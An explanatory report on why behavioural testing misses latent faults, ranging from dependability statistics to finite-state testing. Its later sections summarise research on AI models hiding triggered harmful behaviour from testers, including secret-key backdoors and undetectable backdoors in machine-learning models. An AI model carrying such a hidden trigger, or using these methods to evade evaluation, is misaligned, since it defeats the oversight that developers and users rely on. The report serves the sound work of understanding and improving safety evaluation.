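# Detecting Latent Faults in Self-Modifying Systems by Behavioural Testing Alone

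## What is a latent fault, and which systems change themselves?

A latent fault is a defect that exists in a system but has not yet made it visibly misbehave. Behavioural testing, also called black-box testing, means running a system on chosen inputs and judging it only by its outputs and actions, without examining its code or inner workings. Programmers have known since the 1960s that such testing misses some faults. The problem has become more pressing because programs now write a large share of new software, and because some AI systems keep changing their own memory, tools, code or learned parameters after testing ends.

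Test results apply only to the version of the system that was tested, and a self-modifying system may have changed since. Even if it has not, some faults cause trouble only in circumstances that no test covered.

### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineers, who study how far people can justifiably rely on computer systems, distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state, such as a wrong number in memory, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a mistaken line in the program. A fault is active while it produces errors and dormant the rest of the time.

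A subscription service might store each renewal date as a day, a month and a year, and calculate the next one by adding 1 to the year. The fault exists from the moment a programmer writes that line, but on almost every date it is dormant and does no harm. Someone who joins on 14 June 2027, for example, renews on 14 June 2028. When a customer joins on 29 February 2028, the fault becomes active, and the program stores a renewal date of 29 February 2029, which does not exist. The database now contains an error, though nobody sees anything wrong. The fault is dormant again on 1 March 2028, but the error remains. Each night the billing program searches for subscriptions due that day, and because it never finds this one, a customer with a valid card on file loses the service in 2029. That loss of service is the failure, and it happens a year after the error that led to it. According to Avižienis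 and colleagues, most internal faults move back and forth between dormant and active in this way.

An error does not always lead to a failure. If the customer cancels in the autumn, the program deletes the record, including the bad date. A second routine that rejects impossible dates would also stop the error, whether or not its programmer had this fault in mind. A test can therefore activate a fault without revealing it. For example, a tester might set the clock to 29 February, sign up a customer and check only that the confirmation page appears. The program would pass even though the test had activated the fault.

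This report uses "latent fault" to mean any fault that has not yet led to a visible failure. The fault may be dormant, or it may have been filling a database with bad dates for months. Engineers use the similar term "latent error" to mean an undetected error.

The leap-year fault is easy to reproduce once someone suspects it. Avižienis and colleagues call such faults solid and contrast them with elusive faults, which depend on intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests. For example, two operations might collide only when the load on a server passes a certain level. They write that most of the faults that remain in large, complex software after development are elusive. Their taxonomy also includes deliberate faults, such as logic bombs and trapdoors, which a malicious developer plants during development to do harm later. A backdoor is a similar planted fault that stays inactive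 until it receives one specific signal.

### What a behavioural test can show

A latent fault's trigger is the input, state or circumstance that turns it into a failure. In the example, the trigger is a sign-up on 29 February followed by a year without a cancellation. A behavioural test finds a fault only if it supplies the trigger and there is a way to tell that the result is wrong. This second requirement is met by a test oracle, which can be a table of correct answers, an older program, a person reading the output or, more recently, another AI model.

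Oracles can be wrong too. The specification, the precise statement of what the program must do, may leave open whether a subscription that starts on 29 February should renew on 28 February or 1 March. The oracle then has to treat one date as correct, and customers may disagree with the choice. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by the system's purpose rather than its specification, so a program can follow its specification exactly and still fail. The fault is then in the specification, and people may recognise it only from the consequences.

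Testers also have to choose which inputs to try. The mix of inputs and situations that a system encounters in real use is its deployment distribution, and a test suite is usually a small and unrepresentative sample of it. A rare trigger can still cause many failures at once. Only one day in 1,461 is a leap day, but a company with ten thousand sign-ups a day will store ten thousand bad dates on it.

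Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, used a machine at his university to show why testing every input can be impractical. Its circuitry could multiply any two 27-bit whole numbers, giving 2^54, or about 18 quadrillion, possible multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, checking them all would take more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users could not know in advance which ones they would need, so every one had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

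Larger programs are more likely to contain faults. Dijkstra estimated that if each of a program's N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like p^N. By this estimate, a program with a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

The remark is a little too strong. Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that a function with a finite set of inputs can be proved correct by trying them all, and that tests do establish correctness for the inputs they cover. This exception applies to small components but helps little with an AI agent that accepts any text.

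Dijkstra proposed that we stop treating the program as a black box. In the essay *EWD268*, he held that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program text. Methods that read a system's code, weights or internal activity are now called white-box methods. Dijkstra's advice assumes that a person can reason about the text and that the text doesn't change afterwards. Neither assumption is safe for the systems described next.

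### Systems that change themselves

Avižienis and colleagues divide a system's life into a development phase, which ends when the system passes its acceptance tests, and a use phase. They count every modification during use as maintenance, which they treat as further development, with the same chances to introduce faults. They also say that maintenance involves an outside agent, such as a repairman. A self-modifying system makes these changes itself, possibly after every task, and may not go through another acceptance test afterwards.

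Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give a compact description of the process for agents built on large language models. Let θ stand for everything in the agent that can change: the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow. The agent attempts a task and leaves a trajectory τ, the record of the situations it met and the actions it took. It then receives feedback r, either from its surroundings or from its own critique of the attempt. An update rule f turns all this into the next version:

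θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The next task starts from θ′, and the cycle repeats, so after a hundred tasks the agent may be a hundred updates away from the one its developers tested. The designers aim to choose an f that maximises total utility over the tasks, where utility typically means performance on those tasks. An update that raises the score therefore counts as an improvement even if it adds a fault that none of the tasks triggers.

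*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts a change as self-modification only if it lasts. An agent that saves a note and consults it a month later has changed itself. A chatbot that takes account of what a user typed ten minutes ago is only using its working state, which disappears when the task ends.

The survey sorts systems by which part changes. Some update the model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. Others keep the model fixed and change the scaffold, which consists of the standing instructions, memory, tools and control logic around the model. The table gives an example of each main kind. Shao and colleagues describe all of these examples except the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own source code.

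| What changes | Example | How the change comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | SEAgent, which operates a computer | It finds the steps that caused its recent failures and concentrates its training on them |
| Memory | SE-Agent, which writes code | It distils strategies from past attempts and draws on them in new tasks |
| Tools | Alita | It writes tools in the course of a task and keeps them for later ones |
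| Workflow | AFlow | It searches among possible workflows, expressed as code, using feedback from running them |
| Source code | Darwin Gödel Machine | It edits the program that it runs on |
| Successor | AgentGen | It generates environments and planning tasks, which then serve to train an agent |

Testers need to look for different problems in changes to the weights and changes to the scaffold. Ren and colleagues note that weight updates are slow and costly and affect the model's behaviour everywhere. Scaffold changes are quicker, easier to undo and more dependent on context, so their faults can be harder to find. For example, a bad entry in an agent's memory may have no effect until a task causes the agent to retrieve it. The entry behaves like a dormant fault with its own trigger, and a general test of the agent could easily miss it.

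The idea of a self-modifying system is much older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules. According to the survey, its success depended heavily on a user who read the results and pruned the unproductive rules by hand, so Lenat himself served as the oracle. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 is at the opposite extreme. It is a theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving that the change will raise its expected reward.

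The systems in the last row of the table could change themselves much more than they do now. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. As of June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had not reached that point. People there still chose most of the goals but no longer wrote most of the code.

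### How much code machines now write

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By October, Claude was writing 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on Anthropic's stock-market filing. Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) reported that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve this code. The share was 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

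Figures from outside the AI companies are lower, partly because they measure different things. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Simone Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python and ran it on more than 30 million contributions to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates that figure to the end of 2024, so it predates most of the growth at Anthropic and Google.

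*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) took a stricter approach and counted only changes whose authors openly declared AI involvement. Across 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the software packages that other programs depend on most, the share of these changes rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. These figures are lower bounds on AI involvement because disclosure is voluntary. They also depend on which projects and kinds of declaration are included. The research firm RedMonk looked for two kinds of declaration in fifteen large projects and found less than 1% for the first half of 2026. The wider study looked for four kinds and found 4.13% over the same months.

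No single percentage covers the whole industry, but every series that runs over time rises steeply. Favaro and Clark expect human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its public website. All of those bugs had reached users, so they had also got past whatever tests Anthropic was running at the time.

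## How much does a clean test record prove?

Clean tests cannot rule out a latent fault, but they put a probable upper limit on how often its trigger comes up. That limit depends on the number of tests.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that one use of the system ends in a failure. A single use passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent uses all pass with probability

(1 − p)^n

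Suppose a fault spoils one use in 1,000, and uses are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the result of any other. A run of 1,000 tests then has a 37% chance of missing the fault, and a run of 3,000 has a 5% chance.

The same formula shows how large p could still be after n clean tests. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is close to 0.05, so setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. Thus n tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure probability, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If p were larger than that, a run of n tests would come out clean less than 5% of the time.

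In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) derives the general form for tests of AI models. A tester needs ln(1/η)/ε random queries to hit a trigger with probability at least 1 − η, where ε is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. Reducing the chance of missing it from 5% to 1% raises the number of queries needed from about 3/ε to 4.6/ε. For the leap-year fault in the subscription service, ε is 1 in 1,461, so a tester needs about 4,400 random sign-up dates for a 95% chance of hitting 29 February.

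For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of tests. If failures arrive at a constant rate, t hours without a failure give an upper bound of 3/t per hour on that rate. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, its developers would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years.

The US Federal Aviation Administration set the one-in-a-billion figure as the limit for catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation in civil aircraft, though it did not count software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the target is not extravagant, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it for 30 years still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

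### Why testing cannot demonstrate very high reliability

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would have to wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system averages 10 billion hours between failures, so the expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, 114,000 years with ten and 114 years with 10,000. They thought budgets would rarely cover more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

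In practice, developers fix a program when it fails and then test it again. A reliability growth model extrapolates from the improvement so far, but this did not avoid the long wait when Butler and Finelli tried it on data from six experimental programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Assuming that the trend would continue until the aviation target was met, they estimated that the last bug developers needed to fix would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

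Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate, called the prior, and updates it as results come in. Suppose the observer starts with no idea of the rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, such an observer should be 99% confident that the next ten hours will be clean, 50% confident of the next 1,000 and 10% confident of the next 9,000. To be 50% confident of another billion clean hours, the observer would first have to see a billion. The same calculation gives the rule of three, because after t₀ clean hours the observer is 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/t₀.

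An observer with some earlier reason for confidence uses a more general version:

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

Here a and b describe the prior. When a is 1, b is equivalent to a number of failure-free hours that the observer credits to the system before testing begins. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours, and wants an even chance of a million more without failure, has to start with a credit of 999,000 hours, so all but a thousandth of the confidence comes from the prior.

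### Faults that surface once in thousands of years

These calculations matter most for faults that rarely cause failures, because testers are likely to miss them. Edward Adams of IBM published evidence in 1984 that software contains such faults. He studied the design errors that customers had reported in IBM software between 1975 and 1980 and estimated how often each would cause a failure for a single user. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his figures for nine major products, and the table below averages them.

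| Average time between failures for one user | Share of the faults | Share of the failures a typical user meets |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The pattern was nearly the same in all nine products. A third of the faults would each affect a given user about once in 5,000 years, and IBM could learn of them only because many customers were running the software at once. Five thousand installations build up 5,000 years of use in one year. The table probably understates the share of very rare faults, since it includes only faults that somebody had already encountered. It is also old and small, but in the mailing-list discussion *What do we know about software reliability?*, Jones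 (2020) calls it one of the few public data sets that record how much people used the software. IBM had that information because it charged by machine usage.

Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, mistakes a share of the faults for a share of the failures. He concludes from the figures that statistical testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of all failures, but the third he sets aside is a third of the faults, and those cause less than 1% of the failures. Ladkin also estimates that the best testing finds faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. By that standard, testers would find only the faults in the bottom two rows of the table, which would remove 1.4% of the faults and prevent 54% of the failures.

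A clean record is therefore much better evidence about how often a system will fail in the near future than about how many latent faults it contains. Strengthening that evidence also takes steadily more testing. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. The faults that caused frequent failures had been fixed, so each remaining fault took longer to find, and removing it improved reliability less.

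Whether rare faults matter depends on how much damage each failure does and how many copies of the program are in use. If a million machines run the same program, a fault that makes each machine fail once in 5,000 years causes about 200 failures a year.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and come from the deployment distribution, that the oracle is reliable, and that the system does not change.

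Tests are often less independent than they look. Suppose a tester makes 3,000 prompts by putting different names and numbers into 100 templates. If a fault depends only on the template, the tester has effectively run 100 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.1%. Repeating a test on an unchanged, deterministic program provides no new evidence. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield analysed an experiment in which the testers restarted the whole suite after every fix. They left the repeated tests out of their measure of usage because tests that had passed before the fix would normally pass again.

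A clean record is weaker evidence still when the number of tests is unknown. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes a large commercial system in which almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later gave almost no trouble. One explanation is that the modules with clean records had received little testing. The researchers could not check this because they had no data on testing effort.

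The mix of conditions the system meets in deployment matters even more. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. Suppose that snow appears in one test drive in 10,000, and that the car always fails in snow but never otherwise. A series of 3,000 test drives has a 74% chance of including no snow. The record is then clean, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. That bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests, and a driver who meets snow on half of all trips would face a failure rate of 50%.

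No cleverer analysis of the same results would help. Srivastava proves that, for some systems, the average error in any estimate of the risk is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

where m is the number of random tests, ε is the trigger's share of test inputs, δ is its share of real use, and L is the difference it makes to the harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the snow example this comes to 9 percentage points, about ninety times the bound that the tester would report. Some triggers are out of reach of any feasible number of tests, even when the tester chooses each query in the light of earlier answers.

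Sampling tests from real traffic reduces the mismatch and tends to find the faults that users meet most often. Cobb and Mills calculated from Adams's figures that testing in proportion to expected use lengthens the average time to failure 21 times as effectively as trying to cover every path through the code. Their calculation assumes that path-covering tests are as likely to find a rare failure as a frequent one. But usage-based tests leave rare faults in place, and their results apply only to the users whose behaviour the testers sampled. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

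The bound weakens as the oracle misses more wrong results. If the oracle detects only half of them, n clean tests bound the failure probability at 6/n. If it always misses one kind of error, the tests give no bound on that kind. The tester who checks only that a confirmation page appears would never find the bad renewal date, however many customers they signed up on 29 February.

When there is no table of correct answers, developers sometimes write a second program from the same specification and compare the outputs. This comparison misses any mistake that both programs make. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli recount, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some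 inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so separate teams make mistakes on the same ones.

Showing that two reliable programs fail independently would itself take too much testing. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two of them would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

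The last assumption is that the system running tomorrow is the same one that passed the tests. Even a bug fix violates this assumption. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, so the only way to gain confidence in a repaired program from its behaviour is to run it for a long time again. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most of the failures he studied to earlier attempts to fix something else. For a self-modifying system, the count of clean tests may have to restart after every task.

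The program can also stay the same while its surroundings change. In the thread that Jones contributed to, Peter Ladkin asks what tests run before 2038 show about how a 32-bit Unix system will behave that year, when its clock overflows. They show nothing about this unless the testers set the clock forward. Martyn Thomas (2020) adds that failure rates rise as people discover, share and exploit a program's vulnerabilities, even if nobody changes the code.

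### What can support a stronger claim

Exhaustive testing, when feasible, removes the need for statistics, provided that the oracle is right and the same input always gives the same output. At a million tests a second, testing a function of one 32-bit number takes 72 minutes, but adding a second such number raises that to about 585,000 years. State that the system remembers between tests also multiplies the number of cases. Even in a large system, a tester can exhaustively test one suspicious part of the input. Trying each date in a four-year cycle once takes 1,461 tests and is certain to include 29 February, while three times as many tests on random dates would still have about a 5% chance of missing it.

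Another response is to run the tests faster. Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years are years of operation, and a computer can sometimes simulate a year of operation in much less time. How much time this saves depends on how often the real system receives an input. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to the aviation target takes 1.3 years. At one input a month, it takes 16 days. A flight-control system receives ten inputs a second, so testing it at the same speed saves no time.

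Running copies in parallel gets round that limit. Ten million simulated copies could build up 10 billion hours of operation in six weeks, which was out of the question in 1993. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back at their earlier paper, accepts that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. It warns that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted. If there is a 1% chance that the equipment passes every test regardless of what the system does, a billion clean results do not lower that chance.

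Stress testing, in which engineers push a system harder than its users will, gives much less support for a numerical claim. A bridge that carries twice its normal load will almost certainly carry the normal load, because its behaviour changes smoothly with weight. Software behaviour doesn't change smoothly like this. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software failures come from particular combinations of events and seldom from too much of any one thing. They consider stress testing useful for finding bugs but poor for measuring reliability.

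That leaves evidence from outside the tests. Bishop and Bloomfield start from an estimate of N, the number of faults in the program at release. A fault that causes failures at rate λ survives t hours of use with probability e^(−λt), if developers find and remove it the first time it strikes. Its expected contribution to the later failure rate is λe^(−λt). This is largest when λ = 1/t, because more frequent faults have probably gone by then and rarer ones do little harm. The largest value is 1/(et), where e is about 2.718, so N faults together contribute at most

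N / (et)

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the expected failure rate is at most one in about 270 hours. The bound fitted records from telephone exchanges and other systems fairly well over the long term, although the failure rate sometimes exceeded it when the software was used in new ways. The bound is little help in showing that software meets the aviation target, since even a program with a single fault would need some 42,000 years of use.

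Conservative Bayesian inference applies the same worst-case reasoning to the observer's prior. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify one. In the conservative version, the observer states only a belief they can defend, such as a 90% chance that the program has no faults at all, then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the worst result.

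After n clean tests, an assessor with no prior knowledge gives the next n uses an even chance of all passing. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the system had no faults gives them at least a 97% chance, however the remaining 10% of belief is distributed. The worst case is a failure probability of about 0.7/n per use, at which a system could plausibly pass n tests and then fail in the next n uses. Clean tests add almost nothing to confidence in very high reliability. If the target is at most one failure in a billion hours, the remaining 10% could all lie on a failure rate just above it. A few thousand clean hours can hardly distinguish that rate from zero, so the assessor's confidence that the system meets the target stays close to 90%.

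The argument then depends on where the 90% came from. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all of its n previous projects. With no other evidence about the method, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90% this way, a team needs eight earlier programs that were all free of faults and closely comparable to the new one, and it cannot practically establish either.

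Defect counts suggest that the belief that a program has no defects is reasonable only for small programs. The lowest rate Ladkin reports is 0.04 defects per thousand lines, in a 100,000-line smart-card project, which still amounts to about four defects. If defects fell at random at this rate, a program would have at least a 90% chance of containing none only if it was shorter than about 2,600 lines.

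Designers can also require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms have to supply the rest of the protection. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which is realistic for a system that responds only in emergencies and can be simulated quickly. Later targets have been stricter. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini reported that the protection system for a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed for the Sizewell B plant twenty years before.

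## Can a fault exist that no feasible test will find?

Yes, and such a fault is easy to build. Suppose a program accepts any 64-bit number and misbehaves on exactly one of them. One computer testing a million numbers a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. A million computers could do it in seven months, but they would need about 10^19 years if the numbers were 128 bits long.

It is harder to say whether such faults occur by accident. The strongest theorems about hidden faults concern faults that someone hid on purpose.

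### Combination locks

The theory began with finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each input makes it produce an output and move to its next state. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses a turnstile as an example. The turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. A coin unlocks it, and a push then lets one person through and locks it again.

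A faulty turnstile could open for free after one exact sequence of 64 coins and pushes. A wrong step breaks the sequence, and the turnstile works correctly until the sequence is complete. Edward Moore described machines of this kind in 1956, and testers call them combination locks. If the sequence has k steps with b choices at each, a tester may have to try all b^k sequences. For the turnstile, that is 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19. The faulty turnstile needs only six extra bits of memory, because it only has to count from 0 to 63 to track how many steps have been right so far.

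A combination lock is this hard to guess only if it gives no sign that part of a sequence is correct. If the turnstile paused briefly after each correct step, a tester could work out the sequence one step at a time, in at most 128 tries.

### Why a limit on hidden states makes complete testing possible

Without further assumptions, no finite set of tests can prove that a black box matches its specification. As Vaandrager and Melse point out, if the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine could behave correctly for N inputs and go wrong on the next one.

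In *Conformance Testing*, Lee and Yannakakis list the assumptions that make a complete test possible. In the specification, every state must be reachable from every other, and no two states may behave identically. The machine under test must accept the same inputs as the specification, have no more states than the specification, and not change during the test.

With a limit on the number of states, testing can find any fault. A tester who has seen the turnstile block one push and allow another knows that it has at least two states. If it can have no more than two, it cannot also contain a counter, so the tester only has to check that each input, in each state, gives the right output and leads to the right next state. To check what a coin does in the locked state, for example, the tester resets the turnstile, inserts a coin and pushes. If the push succeeds, the coin unlocked it.

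M. P. Vasilevskii (1973) and T. S. Chow (1978) independently developed this procedure into a general method, now called the W-method. For a machine with n states, p possible inputs and a reliable reset, the tests contain on the order of pn³ inputs in total, which is often practical.

Testers can allow for some hidden states, but the cost rises quickly. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the number of tests in the W-method as on the order of

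n² p^(e+1)

where e is the number of extra states that the tester allows for. Each extra state multiplies the work by p. Vaandrager and Melse mention a model of the network software in the FreeBSD operating system that has 55 states and 13 inputs. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about 39,000 tests with no extra states, 15 billion with five and 5 quadrillion with ten. At a million tests a second, five extra states take four hours and ten take 170 years. A better method would not avoid this growth. Gargantini, in *Conformance Testing*, a textbook chapter with the same title as Lee and Yannakakis's, cites Vasilevskii's proof that some machines really do need exponentially long tests.

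Vaandrager and Melse show that such tests catch more than their designers realised. Whether a test suite catches a fault depends on how many inputs it takes to reach the extra states from states the tester already knows how to reach. A W-method suite designed for two extra states catches every faulty machine whose states are all within two inputs of those known states. For the FreeBSD model, that includes machines with up to 9,309 states. Such tests still cannot find the fault in the 64-step turnstile, because it takes too many inputs to reach. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) extends the W-method to a more general class of machines, but its suites are also complete only for a stated set of possible faults.

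A self-modifying system violates two of the assumptions, because it changes during testing and has no useful limit on its states. A tester could try to avoid the first problem by treating the agent, its memory and its update rule as one machine with fixed rules, but every possible content of the memory then counts as a separate state. A thousand bytes of notes can take 2^8000 forms, and an agent that writes its own tools keeps adding more. Storage is finite, so the number of states is too, but no test suite could allow for that many. Developers can restore a useful limit by freezing the agent and restricting its memory, though the test result then applies only to the frozen version.

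### What Rice's theorem rules out

Reading the code avoids the combination lock problem because the sequence is written there, but this approach also has limits. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it finishes. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program would ever store an impossible date. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then stores 29 February 2029. The new program would store that date only if P finished, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program finishes, which contradicts Turing's result.

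Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but it does not rule out checking a particular program. A programmer can find the leap-year fault by reading a few lines of code, and can prove that the corrected version is free of it. A checker can also be useful without covering every case, if it sometimes returns "don't know" or rejects some sound programs along with the faulty ones. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. If a program's memory is fixed, a checker could in principle trace every state, although this usually takes far too long.

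The theorem matters more for a self-modifying system, because a checker that has to approve the system's changes may face almost any program. No checker can approve all the safe changes and reject all the unsafe ones. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change will help, so it misses any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove.

### How wrong a risk estimate can be

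Srivastava's bound for random tests, (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, used in the example of the car in snow, comes from a model with an internal switch. On most inputs the switch is off, and the model behaves exactly like a safe one. A trigger turns the switch on, and the model does harm. As before, m is the number of tests, ε and δ are the shares of test inputs and of real use that contain the trigger, and L is the extra harm. Any method of estimating the risk has an average error at least as large as this bound, either on the model with the switch or on a safe model that behaves the same when the switch is off.

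The factor (1 − ε)^m is the chance that none of the tests contains a trigger. When that happens, the two models give the same results, so the tester must make the same estimate for both. Their true risks differ by δL, so the errors on the two models average at least δL/2. Srivastava's proof is less direct and gives half this bound.

Suppose a trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 but in half of all inputs in use, and always causes the maximum harm. Then ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 tests will not include the trigger, and the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. The true risk is 0 for the safe model and 0.5 for the faulty one. After a clean run, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate for either model.

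This fault can still be found despite the bound, but 10,000 tests are too few for such a rare trigger. With 300,000 tests, the tester has a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once, and the bound falls to 0.006.

A tester may also choose each input in the light of earlier answers. For this adaptive tester, Srivastava proves a separate bound:

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

The proof spreads the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so every new input has the same chance ε of being a trigger, however cleverly the tester chooses it. With the numbers above, the bound is about 0.000002, roughly fifty thousand times smaller than the bound for random tests. Srivastava acknowledges that triggers spread this way are, on average, as rare in use as in tests. The adaptive bound therefore does not show that a resourceful tester would badly underestimate the risk. For that to happen, something must make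 the triggers common in use while keeping the tester from finding them.

A secret key can hide a fault from every feasible test. In another of Srivastava's theorems, whoever controls the deployment has a key that turns every input into a trigger, so that δ = 1. A tester without the key can do only negligibly better than guessing whether the model is safe. The theorem assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. It also assumes that the tester cannot run the model's own function separately, because anyone who could would be able to make triggers.

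Hiding a fault from every feasible test does not require cryptography. If a model stored a random 128-bit password and misbehaved only when an input contained it, a tester who saw only outputs would have to guess the whole password at once.

Srivastava's more hopeful result is for testers who can look inside the model. They use a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether the switch is on. To estimate the risk to within r, with a probability of at most η of missing that target, they need

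(18 / γ²r²) ln(12/η)

samples, where γ measures the quality of the probe. For a probe that is right 90% of the time whether the switch is on or off, γ is 0.8. An estimate within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, then takes about 62,000 samples from real use and as many from the tests.

The comparison with black-box testing is unfair because the black-box testers in Srivastava's theorems have no samples from real use. If they could sample real use and had an oracle to score the outputs, they would need only about 740 samples by a standard formula. The improvement in this result therefore comes from access to real use. The probe could still be valuable where no oracle can score the outputs.

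### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can detect

Inspecting a system's internals does not always reveal a fault either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test data, but the company has planted a backdoor and kept the key. Anyone with the key can get a loan application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

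"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the backdoor's secret key can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The paper proves that such backdoors exist in two forms, which differ in how much of the model the inspector can see.

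| | Black-box form | White-box form |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector can use | The model's outputs on any inputs | The complete model, including its weights, and the training data |
| Which models it covers | Any classifier | Models trained on random Fourier features, and simple networks with one hidden layer |
| What it assumes | Nobody can forge a secure digital signature | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden groups in random networks, are too hard to solve efficiently |

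In the black-box form of the backdoor, an inspector who can query both the original model and the backdoored one cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. Seeing some of the altered inputs does not help the inspector make new ones. But this form does not protect the attacker against an inspector who reads the weights.

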